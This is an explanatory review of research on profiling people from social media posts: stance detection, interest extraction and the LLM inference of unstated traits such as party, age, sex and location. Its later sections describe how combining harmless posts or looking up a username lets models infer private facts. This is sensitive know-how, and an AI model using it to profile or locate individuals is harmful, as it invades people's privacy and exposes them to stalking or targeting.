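Mohammad and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their five targets, because the words that reveal a stance on abortion don't help identify one on climate change. This approach can't work for profiling, because people post about thousands of topics, and some, such as Fenner Street, have no labelled training data. Researchers therefore test models on targets that do not appear in the training examples, which they call the zero-shot setting.

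Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, built a dataset called VAST for detecting stance on topics with few or no training examples, using readers' comments from the debate pages of *The New York Times*. It has 5,634 topics, at least half of which have only one example. The 3,006 test records cover 759 topics, of which 600 do not occur in the training data. An LLM may still have met these topics in its earlier training. A model that has never had a labelled example about charter schools has probably been trained on a great deal of text about them, and maybe on the dataset itself, but it will have no such background on a street closure in a small town.

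A short description of the target can help a model identify the author's stance. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, gave four mid-sized LLMs a description of each target written by another LLM. When the prompt contained no labelled examples, the descriptions raised macro-F1 by an average of 5.1 points on the 2016 tweets and 3.5 points on tweets about company mergers. They made almost no difference on German tweets about pandemic measures.

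The target of an opinion can be a claim, such as "The closure will not cause problems for deliveries", as well as a noun phrase, such as "the Fenner Street closure". Wendy is in favour of the closure but, judging by her reply to the shopkeeper, probably against the claim. A model can mislabel her stance on the claim if it misses the "not" or treats support for a policy as acceptance of every claim made for it.

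Replies often need the earlier conversation. Li and colleagues extend the function to include it:

ŷₙ = f(t, (sₙ, uₙ), Hₙ)

Here uₙ is the latest message, sₙ is its author and Hₙ is everything said before, with a record of who said it. Even with the shopkeeper's message, software interpreting Wendy's reply still has to work out what the shopkeeper thinks, whether Wendy agrees, and how far her agreement goes. A rule that counts anyone who agrees with an opponent as an opponent would misclassify her.

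In *MMDS-Bench*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of these steps fails. They collected 3,482 pairs of posts and replies from X, all with images, and asked 12 models whether each reply agreed, disagreed, asked a question or did something else. For 800 pairs, the models also had to explain the post, the reply and the relation between them, and other LLMs graded the explanations from 1 to 5. When a model chose the wrong label, its explanations still averaged 4.51 for the post and 4.24 for the reply, but only 2.20 for the relation. The relation score is low partly because the graders knew the correct label. The other two scores are better evidence, and they indicate that the models usually understood both messages even when they chose the wrong label.

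The models also labelled too many replies as disagreeing. Across all 12, they gave that label to about 40% of the replies that agreed with a post. Several of the models were small, and even the large ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest.

### How accurate current models are

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison on two datasets, VAST and ZS-CSD. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ZS-CSD, which consists of conversations from the Chinese platform Weibo. Its targets include noun phrases and claims. The test set has 2,584 records, and none of its targets appear in the training set.

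The researchers tested four general LLMs and Jev, a model that only chooses between given options. These five received definitions of the labels but no examples. For reference, the researchers also trained two small Qwen models on labelled examples from each dataset. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | VAST (English comments) | ZS-CSD (Chinese conversations) | ZS-CSD, noun phrases | ZS-CSD, claims |
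|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 63.5 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the task | 79.9 | 60.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the task | 74.5 | 56.1 | Not reported | Not reported |

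On single English comments, the five untrained models scored within 4.3 points of one another, and the small trained Qwen2.5-7B beat them all. On conversations, however, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored at least 14 points higher than the other three untrained models. Labelling all 3,006 VAST records cost $3.90 with GPT-5.6 and seven cents with Jev, but an analyst who picked a cheap model for its score on single comments could get much worse results on replies.

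The two datasets also differ in language, website and kinds of target, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of conversation alone. Within ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 scored 79.7 on conversations with two messages and 68.2 on those with six or more. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell less, from 74.8 to 70.1.

All five models did worse on claims than on noun phrases, by 6 to 12 points. Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they often contain negations or conditions. That is plausible, but the test set has only 17 noun phrases and 28 claims, so a few difficult topics among the claims could produce much of the gap in all five models.

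Progress has been fast, but datasets vary in difficulty, so no single number gives the accuracy of stance detection in general. When Ding and colleagues published ZS-CSD, a set of Chinese conversations, in 2025, the best score was 43.8, from a model they had trained for the task. GPT-4o mini scored 38.2. The best zero-shot score on another set of Chinese conversations, *C-MTCSD* (2025), was 64.1.

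The best current systems may do better than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues switched off the LLMs' step-by-step reasoning and newer models have come out since. They also sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 records at a time and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25, but sent the other three untrained models one at a time, which may have affected the scores. More reasoning might not help, though. When Beck and colleagues asked their four mid-sized models to reason step by step, all four scored lower on three of the four datasets. One model's macro-F1 on English pandemic tweets fell from 65.1 to 55.3.

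### What "neutral" covers

GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on ZS-CSD. It confused "favour" with "against" in only 35 of them. In the other 620 (95%), it either answered "neutral" where the annotators had marked a stance or gave a stance where they had marked "neutral". The published counts combine these last two kinds of error, so they do not show which was more common.

Part of the difficulty is that "neutral" stands for several different things. The instructions that Li and colleagues gave the models define it as having no discernible stance, being unrelated to the target, merely reporting information, or being too ambiguous to label. Under that definition, all four of these posts would probably be neutral towards the Fenner Street closure:

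| Post | What a profile could fairly record about the closure |
|---|---|
| "Good arguments on both sides. I honestly can't decide." | Undecided |
| "Nine tomato plants on one small balcony and I regret nothing." | Nothing |
| "Well. Fenner Street closes tomorrow." | Knows about it; view unclear |
| The traders' headline, reposted without comment | Shared a critical headline; reason unknown |

Only the first of the four authors has expressed a neutral attitude. If a profile stores the same label for all four, the other three will also look like moderates, even though they haven't stated a position.

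Neutrality seems to be rare in the data. Mohammad and colleagues originally gave their annotators separate options for a neutral tweeter and for a tweet with no clue to the tweeter's stance. The annotators marked less than 1% of the tweets as neutral, so the researchers merged the two options into "neither". Nearly all the tweets with that label therefore give no clue to the tweeter's stance. Ding and colleagues also use one label both for people who neither support nor oppose the target and for comments irrelevant to it.

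In VAST, most of the neutral examples are artificial. The annotators produced only 350, so Allaway and McKeown made thousands more by pairing comments with randomly chosen topics. One comment about looking up health information online is labelled neutral towards "home schoolers". A model can get such cases right just by detecting that the comment and the topic are unrelated. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 82.1 for neutral on VAST but 58.7 on ZS-CSD, where annotators chose targets that fitted each conversation. The VAST score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can recognise someone who is undecided.

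Ambiguous posts can also be labelled "favour" or "against", sometimes because the labelling rules require it. Mohammad and colleagues told annotators to count a tweet as supporting or opposing the target even if it only repeated someone else's view, such as in a retweet or a news story, and they could not infer the tweeter's own stance. Under that rule, Wendy's repost counts as opposing the closure.

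Annotators also tend to pick a side when asked for one. Allaway and McKeown let annotators correct a topic that made no sense for a comment, but the annotators did so only 30% of the time and were inclined to choose a stance even on topics as vague as "everyone". Mohammad and colleagues removed ambiguous tweets before testing, setting aside the 28% on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed about the stance. Scores on the remaining tweets overstate how well software would do on everything a person posts.

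Models have a similar tendency to see opinions in neutral tweets, and information about the author can make it worse. Beck and colleagues added to the prompt up to ten of the author's other tweets, choosing those most similar to the one being classified. Without labelled examples, this raised the average macro-F1 by 4.5 points on English tweets about the pandemic, but it made no difference on the 2016 tweets and lowered the score by 3.2 points on the tweets about mergers. When the extra tweets turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer was usually "favour" or "against", as it was in more than 90% of such errors on the pandemic tweets. The researchers conclude that a user's other tweets lead models to see an opinion even where the correct label is neutral.

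An analyst can avoid some of these errors by labelling posts that express a neutral view separately from posts that give no evidence of the author's view, a distinction the 2016 dataset dropped. With an LLM, the analyst only has to change the instruction, but would still have to check how reliably the model tells the two apart. Posts that give no evidence should then add nothing to the author's profile on that issue.

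## Building one person's profile of interests and attitudes from many posts

To turn labelled posts into a profile, software must identify a person's interests and, separately, their attitude to each one. For example, Wendy may post about the number 9 bus more than anything else and still dislike it.

### Extracting interests

The simplest interest profile is a list of words with scores. Raw counts make poor scores, because words that everybody uses fill the top of the list. The usual remedy is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". Piao and Breslin (2017), in *Inferring User Interests in Microblogging Social Networks*, a survey of more than 50 studies, give a version for social media that compares a person with other users:

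score = f × log(N / n)

Here f is how often the person has used the word, N is the number of users in the data, and n is the number of users who have used the word at least once.

Suppose the data cover 10,000 users, and one of them, Wendy, has used "today" 30 times, "bus" 20 times and "tomato" 12 times in 200 posts. If 9,500 of the users have written "today", 4,000 "bus" and 500 "tomato", her scores for the three words (with natural logarithms) are 1.5, 18.3 and 35.9. "Tomato" scores highest because few other users have written it. A misspelling that only Wendy makes would score 46 after five uses, so analysts usually drop very rare words.

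A word list can't distinguish Apple the company from the fruit. It also treats "tomato", "seedling" and "compost" as unrelated. Topic models address the second problem by finding groups of words that tend to occur together. The best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each person's posts as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities:

P(word | person) = sum over all topics of P(word | topic) × P(topic | person)

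If 20% of Wendy's words come from a topic in which "tomato" has a probability of 0.03, and no other topic includes the word, "tomato" should make up 0.6% of her words. The program starts with only the words, so it has to infer the topics and each person's mix of them. A common method assigns each word to a random topic, then revises the assignments many times, favouring topics that are already common in that person's posts and already have that word assigned to them often. "Tomato" and "compost" end up in the same topic because the same people use both. An analyst looks at the topic's most probable words and names it "gardening".

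A single post has too few words for topic modeling to work well. Piao and Breslin describe how Weng and colleagues therefore joined all of a user's tweets into one document, then represented each user as a mixture of 50 topics.

Entity linking matches names in a post to entries in a reference source such as Wikipedia. It can identify the football club and the player Theo Walcott in a tweet about "Arsenal winger Walcott", then move up to a broader category such as English football. It can also distinguish the two meanings of "apple" if the context is clear. However, Piao and Breslin report that it misses many entities in tweets, partly because people write informally. Reference sources can also lack new or local subjects. For example, Wikipedia is unlikely to have an article on Fenner Street.

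Some systems add related interests that the person has never mentioned. Someone who writes about iPhones may get other Apple products added to their profile. Trikha and colleagues, in another study that Piao and Breslin cover, added topics that often appear alongside the person's known interests in other people's profiles, so a hip-hop fan's profile could come to include Lady Gaga. This may improve recommendations, but a profile should mark such entries as guesses, since none of the person's posts support them.

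### Interest summaries by LLMs

An LLM can describe an interest in a phrase, such as "grows tomatoes on a balcony", instead of scoring words. How specific that description is depends partly on how the software arranges the input. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, summarised what people had watched on a large video platform. From a plain list of one viewer's video titles, an LLM produced "bengali tv shows". When the software first grouped similar videos, the LLM named four individual series.

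In *SocialPersona*, which tests interest profiles built from social media timelines, GPT-5.4 was the best of six models at naming specific interests, but it found only 23% of those in the reference profiles. It was good at identifying which of seven broad areas, such as gaming or pets, a user was interested in, with an F1 of 0.84. Having it summarise 20 posts at a time and merge the summaries raised the share of specific interests it found to 35%, but lowered precision from 60% to 51%. Newer models may do better. LLMs generated the reference profiles and trained annotators corrected them, so the scores don't show whether the users themselves would have agreed with the profiles.

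LLMs can also infer interests that the evidence doesn't support. In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) asked 11 LLMs to infer interests from records of what people had viewed, liked or skipped, and to cite the items that supported each one. The models invented some interests, missed others, and had trouble counting each kind of interaction. It therefore seems safer to have an LLM name and group the subjects of posts, and to count them with ordinary code.

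### Interest, work, anger or a single event

People often write about things they don't particularly like. Suppose Wendy works for a company that sells printers, and her sister ran a marathon last year. The table shows the four subjects Wendy posts about most. To keep the arithmetic simple, it treats all posts on a subject as equally old.

The weights use a formula by Orlandi and colleagues that Piao and Breslin quote:

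x(t) = x₀ × e^(−t/β)

A mention starts with weight x₀, which is 1 here, and has weight x(t) after t days. The larger the constant β, the more slowly the weight falls. With β at 360 days, a mention keeps 37% of its weight after 360 days. The original method does not discount posts less than a week old, but all of Wendy's are older than that. Polarity runs from -1 to 1.

| Subject | Posts | Age in days | Weight after discount | Average polarity | Weight × polarity | Why she posts |
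|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 9 bus | 20 | 60 | 16.9 | -0.5 | -8.5 | It is often late |
| Printers | 15 | 20 | 14.2 | 0.4 | 5.7 | Her job |
| Tomatoes | 12 | 30 | 11.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | Her hobby |
| Marathon | 10 | 300 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | Her sister ran one |

Wendy posts most often about the bus, so a simple count makes it her main interest. Multiplying the number of posts by their average polarity moves tomatoes to the top and the bus to the bottom, which is closer to the truth. But this depends on the software detecting her sarcasm. If it scored her remarks about "fantastic service" as praise and gave the bus posts an average polarity of 0.5, the bus would rank first.

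The combined score also hides how much a person posts about a topic. Someone who wrote ten loving posts about the bus and ten furious ones would score about zero, the same as someone who had never mentioned it. A profile should therefore store attention and attitude separately.

Wendy writes about printers because of her job. The table's numbers can't show this, but her bio or the times of her posts might. The marathon is easier to recognize as a passing interest, because all ten posts about it come from one weekend. *SocialPersona* counted an interest as stable only if evidence for it recurred across the timeline, a rule that would exclude the marathon.

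*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook to infer people's interests, mainly from what they view and how they respond to it rather than from what they write. In an evaluation, 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests the system displayed and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being personally interested, and 29% were passing interests.

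Requiring more evidence removes some of these errors but also removes real interests. Guo and colleagues compared profiles with reference profiles written by an LLM. When they required at least three supporting events for each interest, precision rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of reference interests that the profiles included fell from 46.2% to 28.7%.

Wang and colleagues also found that accurately describing what people watch doesn't always reveal what they like. They showed thousands of users three videos from their own history, with an LLM's label for the set of videos. Among those who remembered the videos, over 80% said the label matched the topic very or extremely closely, but only 71% expressed strong interest in seeing more. Writing a post takes more effort than watching a video, so profiles built from posts may include fewer accidental interests, but they probably include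 more topics that people wrote about only to complain or for work.

### How quickly to discount old posts

With β at 120 days instead of 360, the weight of Wendy's marathon posts would fall from 4.3 to 0.8. The 360-day setting worked better in a user study by Orlandi and colleagues. In earlier experiments on recommending links, Piao and Breslin found that favouring recent posts improved the recommendations up to a point, but favouring them more strongly made the recommendations worse.

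The best way to treat older posts seems to depend on the subject. When recommending research papers, Nishioka and Scherp got better results from using all posts within a fixed period than from gradually discounting older ones. Klout, a company that combined data from several social networks, used a 90-day window for sources of temporary interests and no time limit for sources of more permanent ones, such as professional interests. Many of these studies judged a profile by whether it improved recommendations, which doesn't show that the person would recognise themselves in it.

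LLMs have struggled to tell recent interests from stable ones. *SocialPersona* defined recent interests mainly by evidence from the last 90 days of a timeline. The model that identified them best had an F1 of 0.12, compared with 0.39 for stable interests. Two models labelled nearly every interest stable, even though they had the dates of the posts. The distinction isn't easy for people either. Annotators agreed less on whether an interest was stable or recent (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63) than on whether to accept the interest (0.72).

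### Three ways to combine judgements

To judge which side a person takes, software has to combine the labels of their individual posts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, which used posts to infer which US party people supported, compared three rules:

- **Majority vote:** take the most common label.
- **Confidence-weighted average:** give each label a weight equal to the model's stated confidence, from 1 to 5.
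- **Maximum-confidence vote:** keep only the texts with the highest confidence and take the most common label among them.

Suppose a model labels five posts R, R, R, D and D (R for Republican, D for Democratic), with confidences of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 4. In the average weighted by confidence, R counts as 1 and D as 0, and a result below 0.5 means the person is labeled D.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
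|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Three R, two D | R |
| Confidence-weighted average | (1 + 1 + 2) / (1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 4) = 4/13 = 0.31 | D |
| Maximum-confidence vote | One post has confidence 5, and its label is D | D |

The two rules that use confidence are better only if the model tends to be right when it is confident. Even then, a post with a confidence of 4 may not merit four times the weight of one with a confidence of 1. If errors are independent and the two sides are equally common, the best weight for a post that the model judges correctly with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). This is 1.39 when p is 80%, 0.62 when it is 65% and zero when it is 50%, which is no better than guessing. In the confidence-weighted average, however, five guesses with a confidence of 1 can cancel out one good judgement with a confidence of 5.

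The maximum-confidence vote ignores those weak guesses but can let one post decide the result, as it does here. If that post is sarcastic and the model misclassifies it with high confidence, the other four posts can't correct the mistake.

### When more posts help

Suppose software has to decide whether people are for or against something, and it judges 65% of posts correctly. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 posts is right whenever at least six of the judgements are:

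P = sum from k = 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(11−k) = 0.85

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 11. With three posts the result would be 72%, and with 51 about 99%.

Independence here means that an error on one of a person's posts doesn't make an error on the next one more likely. Errors are rarely independent in this sense, because the same person wrote both posts. For example, the software might judge 80% of posts correctly for five out of eight people, who write plainly, but only 40% for the other three, who are often sarcastic. The average is still 65%, but a majority vote over 11 posts would be right for 99% of the plain writers and 25% of the sarcastic ones, or 71% of people overall.

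With hundreds of posts per person, accuracy would fall to 62.5%, lower than if each person were judged by a single post. The vote would be right for nearly all the plain writers and wrong for nearly all the sarcastic ones.

Reposts create another kind of shared error. If seven of someone's 11 posts repeat the same headline, the software will judge all seven correctly or all seven wrongly. Because seven is a majority, the accuracy stays at 65%. *SocialPersona* gave near-duplicate posts less weight for its reference profiles, which helps with copies but would not help with someone who shares seven different headlines from a newspaper to mock it.

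Combining the judgements of several readers has the same limit. In the study of political alignment, five people read 50 Reddit comments and guessed each writer's party. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote should have been right about 97% of the time. The gap is only two or three comments, so chance could explain it, but some comments probably misled several readers at once.

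Often there are also too few posts to combine. For example, only three of Wendy's 200 posts might be about the Fenner Street closure. On Debate.org, one of the two sites in the political study, the 3,511 users wrote an average of 6.3 arguments each. One word-weight classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.615 on single texts from that site, but only 0.574 after a majority vote for each user. When the researchers limited each person to ten texts, the scores were 0.572 and 0.578, so combining made almost no difference. The higher single-text score without that limit probably came from a few prolific users whose vocabulary the classifier had learned from their other posts.

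Some people post nothing. Piao and Breslin cite a figure of two in five Facebook users who only browse. Some systems profile these people from the accounts they follow, but those accounts may post about many things the follower doesn't care about.

More posts can also make a profile worse if the person has changed their mind. Suppose one of Wendy's neighbours wrote eight posts against the closure 150 days ago and three in favour of it ten days ago. A majority vote would classify the neighbour as against it. Discounting old posts with β at 120 days gives total weights of 2.3 against and 2.8 in favour, which changes the classification to in favour. With β at 360 days, the weights are 5.3 and 2.9, and the classification is against again. The estimate of the neighbour's current opinion shouldn't depend on a setting chosen for recommending links.

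People also don't lose an opinion just because they stop mentioning it. The neighbour might still be just as opposed if they had written only the eight older posts. Recording "against 150 days ago, in favour ten days ago" is more informative than averaging the two positions.

### A 2017 study that reported 76% accuracy

*Sentiment Evaluation* (Jha and Walshe, 2017) described a website that profiled Twitter accounts by sentiment. A visitor entered one or two usernames, and the site counted positive, negative and neutral tweets for the past day, week, month and year, and for all time. The best classifier, a neural network, was 76.46% accurate, compared with 55.80% for VADER alone.

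Those accuracy figures measure agreement with hand labels on single tweets about Apple, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. Jha and Walshe also collected 20,000 to 60,000 tweets for each of several accounts in technology, politics and sport, but the figures do not cover those tweets. They did not ask any account holders whether their profiles were right.

The 76% accuracy is less impressive because so many of the tweets were neutral. Of the 4,364 labelled tweets that the researchers could download, 428 were positive, 475 negative, 2,003 neutral and 1,458 irrelevant. A program that labelled every tweet neutral would have been right 46% of the time, or 69% if the irrelevant tweets were excluded.

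It is also unclear whose opinions the site profiled. The site collected both an account's own tweets and tweets that mentioned the account, and Jha and Walshe wanted to filter out employees who praised their own company. This suggests that a business's profile, at least, partly showed what other people thought of the business.

Even if the 76% applied to everything a person posts, the counts could mislead. Suppose the classifier labelled 76% of neutral tweets correctly and split the rest evenly between positive and negative. Someone who had posted 100 neutral tweets would appear to have written 12 positive and 12 negative ones, and the proportions would be the same with 10,000 tweets.

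## Inferring traits and identity that the person did not state

Software can estimate a person's age and how they vote even if they have never posted either, because people who share a trait also tend to share some tastes, opinions and ways of writing. The same patterns can help identify the owner of an account that doesn't show a real name.

### Why software can infer unstated traits

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had given their age in a survey. News and social concerns were the main topic of 15.3% of the posts by 18- to 24-year-olds and 48.7% of the posts by people aged 65 or over. If someone is equally likely to belong to either group, one such post raises the probability that they are in the older group to 48.7 / (48.7 + 15.3), or 76%. Five such posts out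 of ten raise it to 96% by the same reasoning. The 96% is too high because the calculation treats the posts as independent, and some 20-year-olds post about little except politics.

A post's topic accounts for only part of what it reveals about its writer. Pagan and colleagues had three LLMs choose posts to recommend without any information about who wrote them, and the choices still favoured some groups, such as people over 65. Controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features typically reduced these differences by about a third. Something else in the wording must also vary between groups, but the study could not identify what.

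*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* gives several reasons why people's tastes correlate with their traits. People befriend others like themselves, move to places where similar people live, and learn from those around them which habits and beliefs belong together. Some associations start by chance and then spread. Liking lattes has no logical connection with voting Democratic, but it can help predict a vote if the two occur together often enough.

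Older classifiers had to learn such associations from users whose traits the researchers already knew. LLMs learn many of them during training, from large amounts of text in which people mention their cars, music and politics together.

### Political alignment from non-political posts

The same study tested how well this works for US party alignment. On Debate.org, where users argue for or against a proposition, 3,511 people had stated a party in their profiles (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). They had written 22,265 arguments in 23 categories, from politics to fashion.

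Reddit profiles do not list a party, so the researchers picked 1,000 people from each of two partisan communities, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They chose among people whose comments there had more upvotes than downvotes on average. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person outside those two communities. After cleaning, 1,992 users remained. The researchers treated all of a person's comments in one community as one text.

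GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B labelled each text Republican or Democratic and stated their confidence. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5. On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. GPT-4o did much better once the researchers combined each user's texts by keeping only the labels with the highest confidence:

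| Texts | Macro-F1 per text | Macro-F1 per user |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, non-political | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Reddit, non-political | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, political | 0.776 | 0.829 |

The biggest gain was on non-political Reddit texts, and it seems to have come from finding a few revealing texts rather than from combining many weak hints. Users had 21 non-political texts on average, and the rule kept 2.4 of them. GPT-4o did about as well as chance on the texts where its confidence was lowest but scored above 0.8 where it was highest.

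A longer history is more likely to contain a revealing text. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on a fifth of the data at a time, its score on single non-political Reddit texts stayed at 0.606, but its score per user was only 0.689. This would be expected if each fifth contained only some of a person's texts.

The label "non-political" was also applied too loosely. GPT-4o had sorted the Reddit communities by their descriptions, and it put r/FOXNEWS under news, r/climateskeptics under science and r/Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy. The researchers trained a filter to remove texts that looked political and repeated the test on half of the users. GPT-4o then scored 0.722 per user. The filter probably missed some political texts, because its macro-F1 on Reddit was only 0.673. Llama scored 0.745 per user in this test, though only 0.528 per text, so this kind of inference does not need a large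 commercial model.

Some topics reveal a person's party better than others. GPT-4o inferred Debate.org users' party almost as well from what they wrote about religion (0.742) as from what they wrote about politics (0.750). It scored 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health, and lower for sports, music, fashion and films. The two models did well on much the same topics. Topics tended to be more revealing if their texts resembled political ones (a correlation of 0.57 on Debate.org) or if many of the people who wrote about them also debated politics (0.63).

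The researchers also calculated GPT-4o's average confidence on texts that contained a given word. It was low for "penny", "foods" and "car", and high for "tax" and "abortion" but also for "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats used "Taylor Swift" much more than Republicans did. Both parties used "abortion" about equally, so the model must have relied on what people said about it. These averages do not prove that any one word revealed someone's party, since a comment about Tesla may also mention Elon Musk's politics.

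Profiling strangers would be harder than this test. Everyone in it counted as a Republican or a Democrat, in almost equal numbers, and the models had no "neither" option. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 are Republicans, 30 are Democrats and 40 support neither party. If a model labels 80% of each party's supporters correctly and splits the other 40 people evenly between the parties, only 24 of the 50 people it labels as Democrats will be Democrats.

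The people in the test were also unusually willing to show their politics, either by stating a party or by winning approval in a partisan community. The Reddit labels are inferred from that approval. The five people who mostly guessed commenters' parties correctly were reading comments from the two partisan communities, which indicates that popular comments there sound partisan. This is weaker evidence than asking the commenters how they vote. The study also covers only English-language posts and US parties, so the results may not carry over to countries where party and lifestyle are less closely linked.

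### Age, gender, occupation and location

Much of the current work on other traits builds on *Beyond Memorization*, a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues. According to *SPARC* (2026), the study used 520 real Reddit profiles labelled for eight attributes and showed that LLMs can infer personal information without having memorised the text. Staab and colleagues kept the profiles private because of what the profiles reveal. Later researchers often use SynthPAI instead, a public set of more than 7,800 comments generated by LLMs that were prompted to write as invented people.

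*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reran Staab and colleagues' method with GPT-4o on 269 SynthPAI users. The method correctly inferred 88.7% of the attributes, which were age, sex, education, income, occupation, relationship status, current location and place of birth. Two newer methods scored 88.3% and 86.7%. All three inferred place of birth correctly at least 92% of the time.

The scoring was lenient. An age range counted as correct if it included the true age, and a broader area could count as a correct location, although an advertiser or a stalker can do much less with "somewhere in England" than with a street name. LLMs also wrote the comments, which may contain clearer clues than real ones.

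Khan and colleagues therefore also tested 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in the short labels that Reddit shows beside usernames. The researchers removed comments that directly revealed either trait. The older method was right 92.1% of the time across both traits and 93.8% for sex, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model. The researchers' own method handled every user and was right 80.8% of the time for age and 88.5% for sex. These percentages are not adjusted for the score a program would get by always guessing the more common sex.

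Accuracy in inferring occupation depends heavily on how specific the answer has to be. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave several LLMs 50 tweets by each of 383 verified Twitter users. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate, scoring 78.3% when it chose among 18 occupational groups and 61.9% when it chose among 38. GPT-4o scored 67.6% and 56.1%. Two of the researchers had decided the correct answers by reading each person's bio and tweets, so the scores measure agreement with their judgment. All the users had a bio and more than 500 followers, and such people often tweet about their work.

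GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and current models may well do better. Even very simple programs can detect some traits. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained basic classifiers on Reddit comments to predict gender, whether the writer came from the United States, and whether they were under 25. For each trait, macro-F1 was on average about 0.25 higher than from always guessing the most common answer. These averages include only the combinations of trait and community that had looked promising in earlier runs.

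Communities about personal finance revealed a lot about their users, partly because people there describe their circumstances to get advice. Surprisingly, gender was not especially easy to predict in communities about feminism.

Other kinds of text reveal less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tried to infer traits from people's conversations with chatbots. Classifiers trained on the internal representations of Gemma, an open model, beat simple baselines for most traits but generally had a macro-F1 below 0.3. The scores may be low partly because some traits have many categories, but they are still a reason not to assume that any kind of text is enough to infer someone's traits.

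### Guesses from a username

In the studies above, someone had to collect the posts first, but models that can browse the web may need only an account name. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the X usernames of 1,384 people who had taken a survey in 2018. The models guessed each person's age group, gender, social class and political orientation. They were most accurate for gender and least accurate for politics, and GPT-4o did markedly worse on conservatives than on liberals or moderates.

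Accuracy was above 50% on every trait except for o3 on politics. Alizadeh and colleagues call this well above chance, since three of the traits had three or four possible answers. However, one of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64. The median age in the original survey was 33, so a program that put everyone in that group would probably beat 50% too. Merging "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into one category has a similar effect on politics. Some participants' traits will also have changed since 2018.

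The researchers also created 48 accounts, but X suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and a picture visible. The models' predictions of gender and politics were about as accurate for the suspended accounts as for the accounts with posts. With so few accounts this is only suggestive, but a profile supposedly drawn from someone's posts may come mostly from a first name and a photograph. Another model, Mistral, also answered the questions, mostly wrongly. When it was prompted to explain its answers, its response was that it could not read the accounts at all.

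### How harmless posts add up

A photo of a snack shop, a mention of a station and a screenshot of a late delivery may each fit thousands of people, but together they can point to one neighbourhood. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built SopriBench, a test for this kind of inference, in *What Your Posts Reveal*. They first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle platform, to see how people reveal personal information. They then had an LLM invent 50 users and plan which facts each would leak, and where.

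The invented users' 500 posts, which include 1,569 images, leak 781 facts, or about 16 per user. Of these facts, 8.0% are stated outright in a post, 28.6% are implied by one, and 63.4% can be inferred only by combining several posts. These shares result from how the researchers designed the users, so they do not show how often real people leak facts in each way.

Most tests count a guess as either right or wrong. Peng and colleagues instead weight how specific a correct guess is by how sensitive the fact is:

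exposure score = sum of (g × s) / sum of s

Here g runs from 0 for a wrong guess to 1 for a fully specific one, and s runs from 1 to 5 according to how sensitive the fact is for that person. Suppose Wendy's posts leak her address (s = 5), her job (s = 2) and her hobby (s = 1). If software gets the job and hobby exactly right but identifies only the town she lives in (say g = 0.5), all three guesses are correct. Its exposure score is (2.5 + 2 + 1) / 8, or 0.69, because it did not find her full address, the most sensitive of the three facts.

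A method that used only text had an exposure score of 0.22 on SopriBench. An LLM that could also examine images and search the web and maps scored 0.44. The researchers' system scored 0.55 by keeping uncertain guesses open and checking them against later posts. Its advantage was largest for facts spread over several posts, where it scored 0.56 against 0.39. Without the checking step, it guessed more facts correctly (74% instead of 71%), but the guesses were vaguer or concerned less sensitive facts, and its exposure score fell to 0.50.

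The score covers only the facts the posts give away. A wrong guess counts the same as no guess, and inventing a fact the posts never hinted at carries no penalty. A score of 0.55 is therefore a poor measure of how much of the resulting profile is true.

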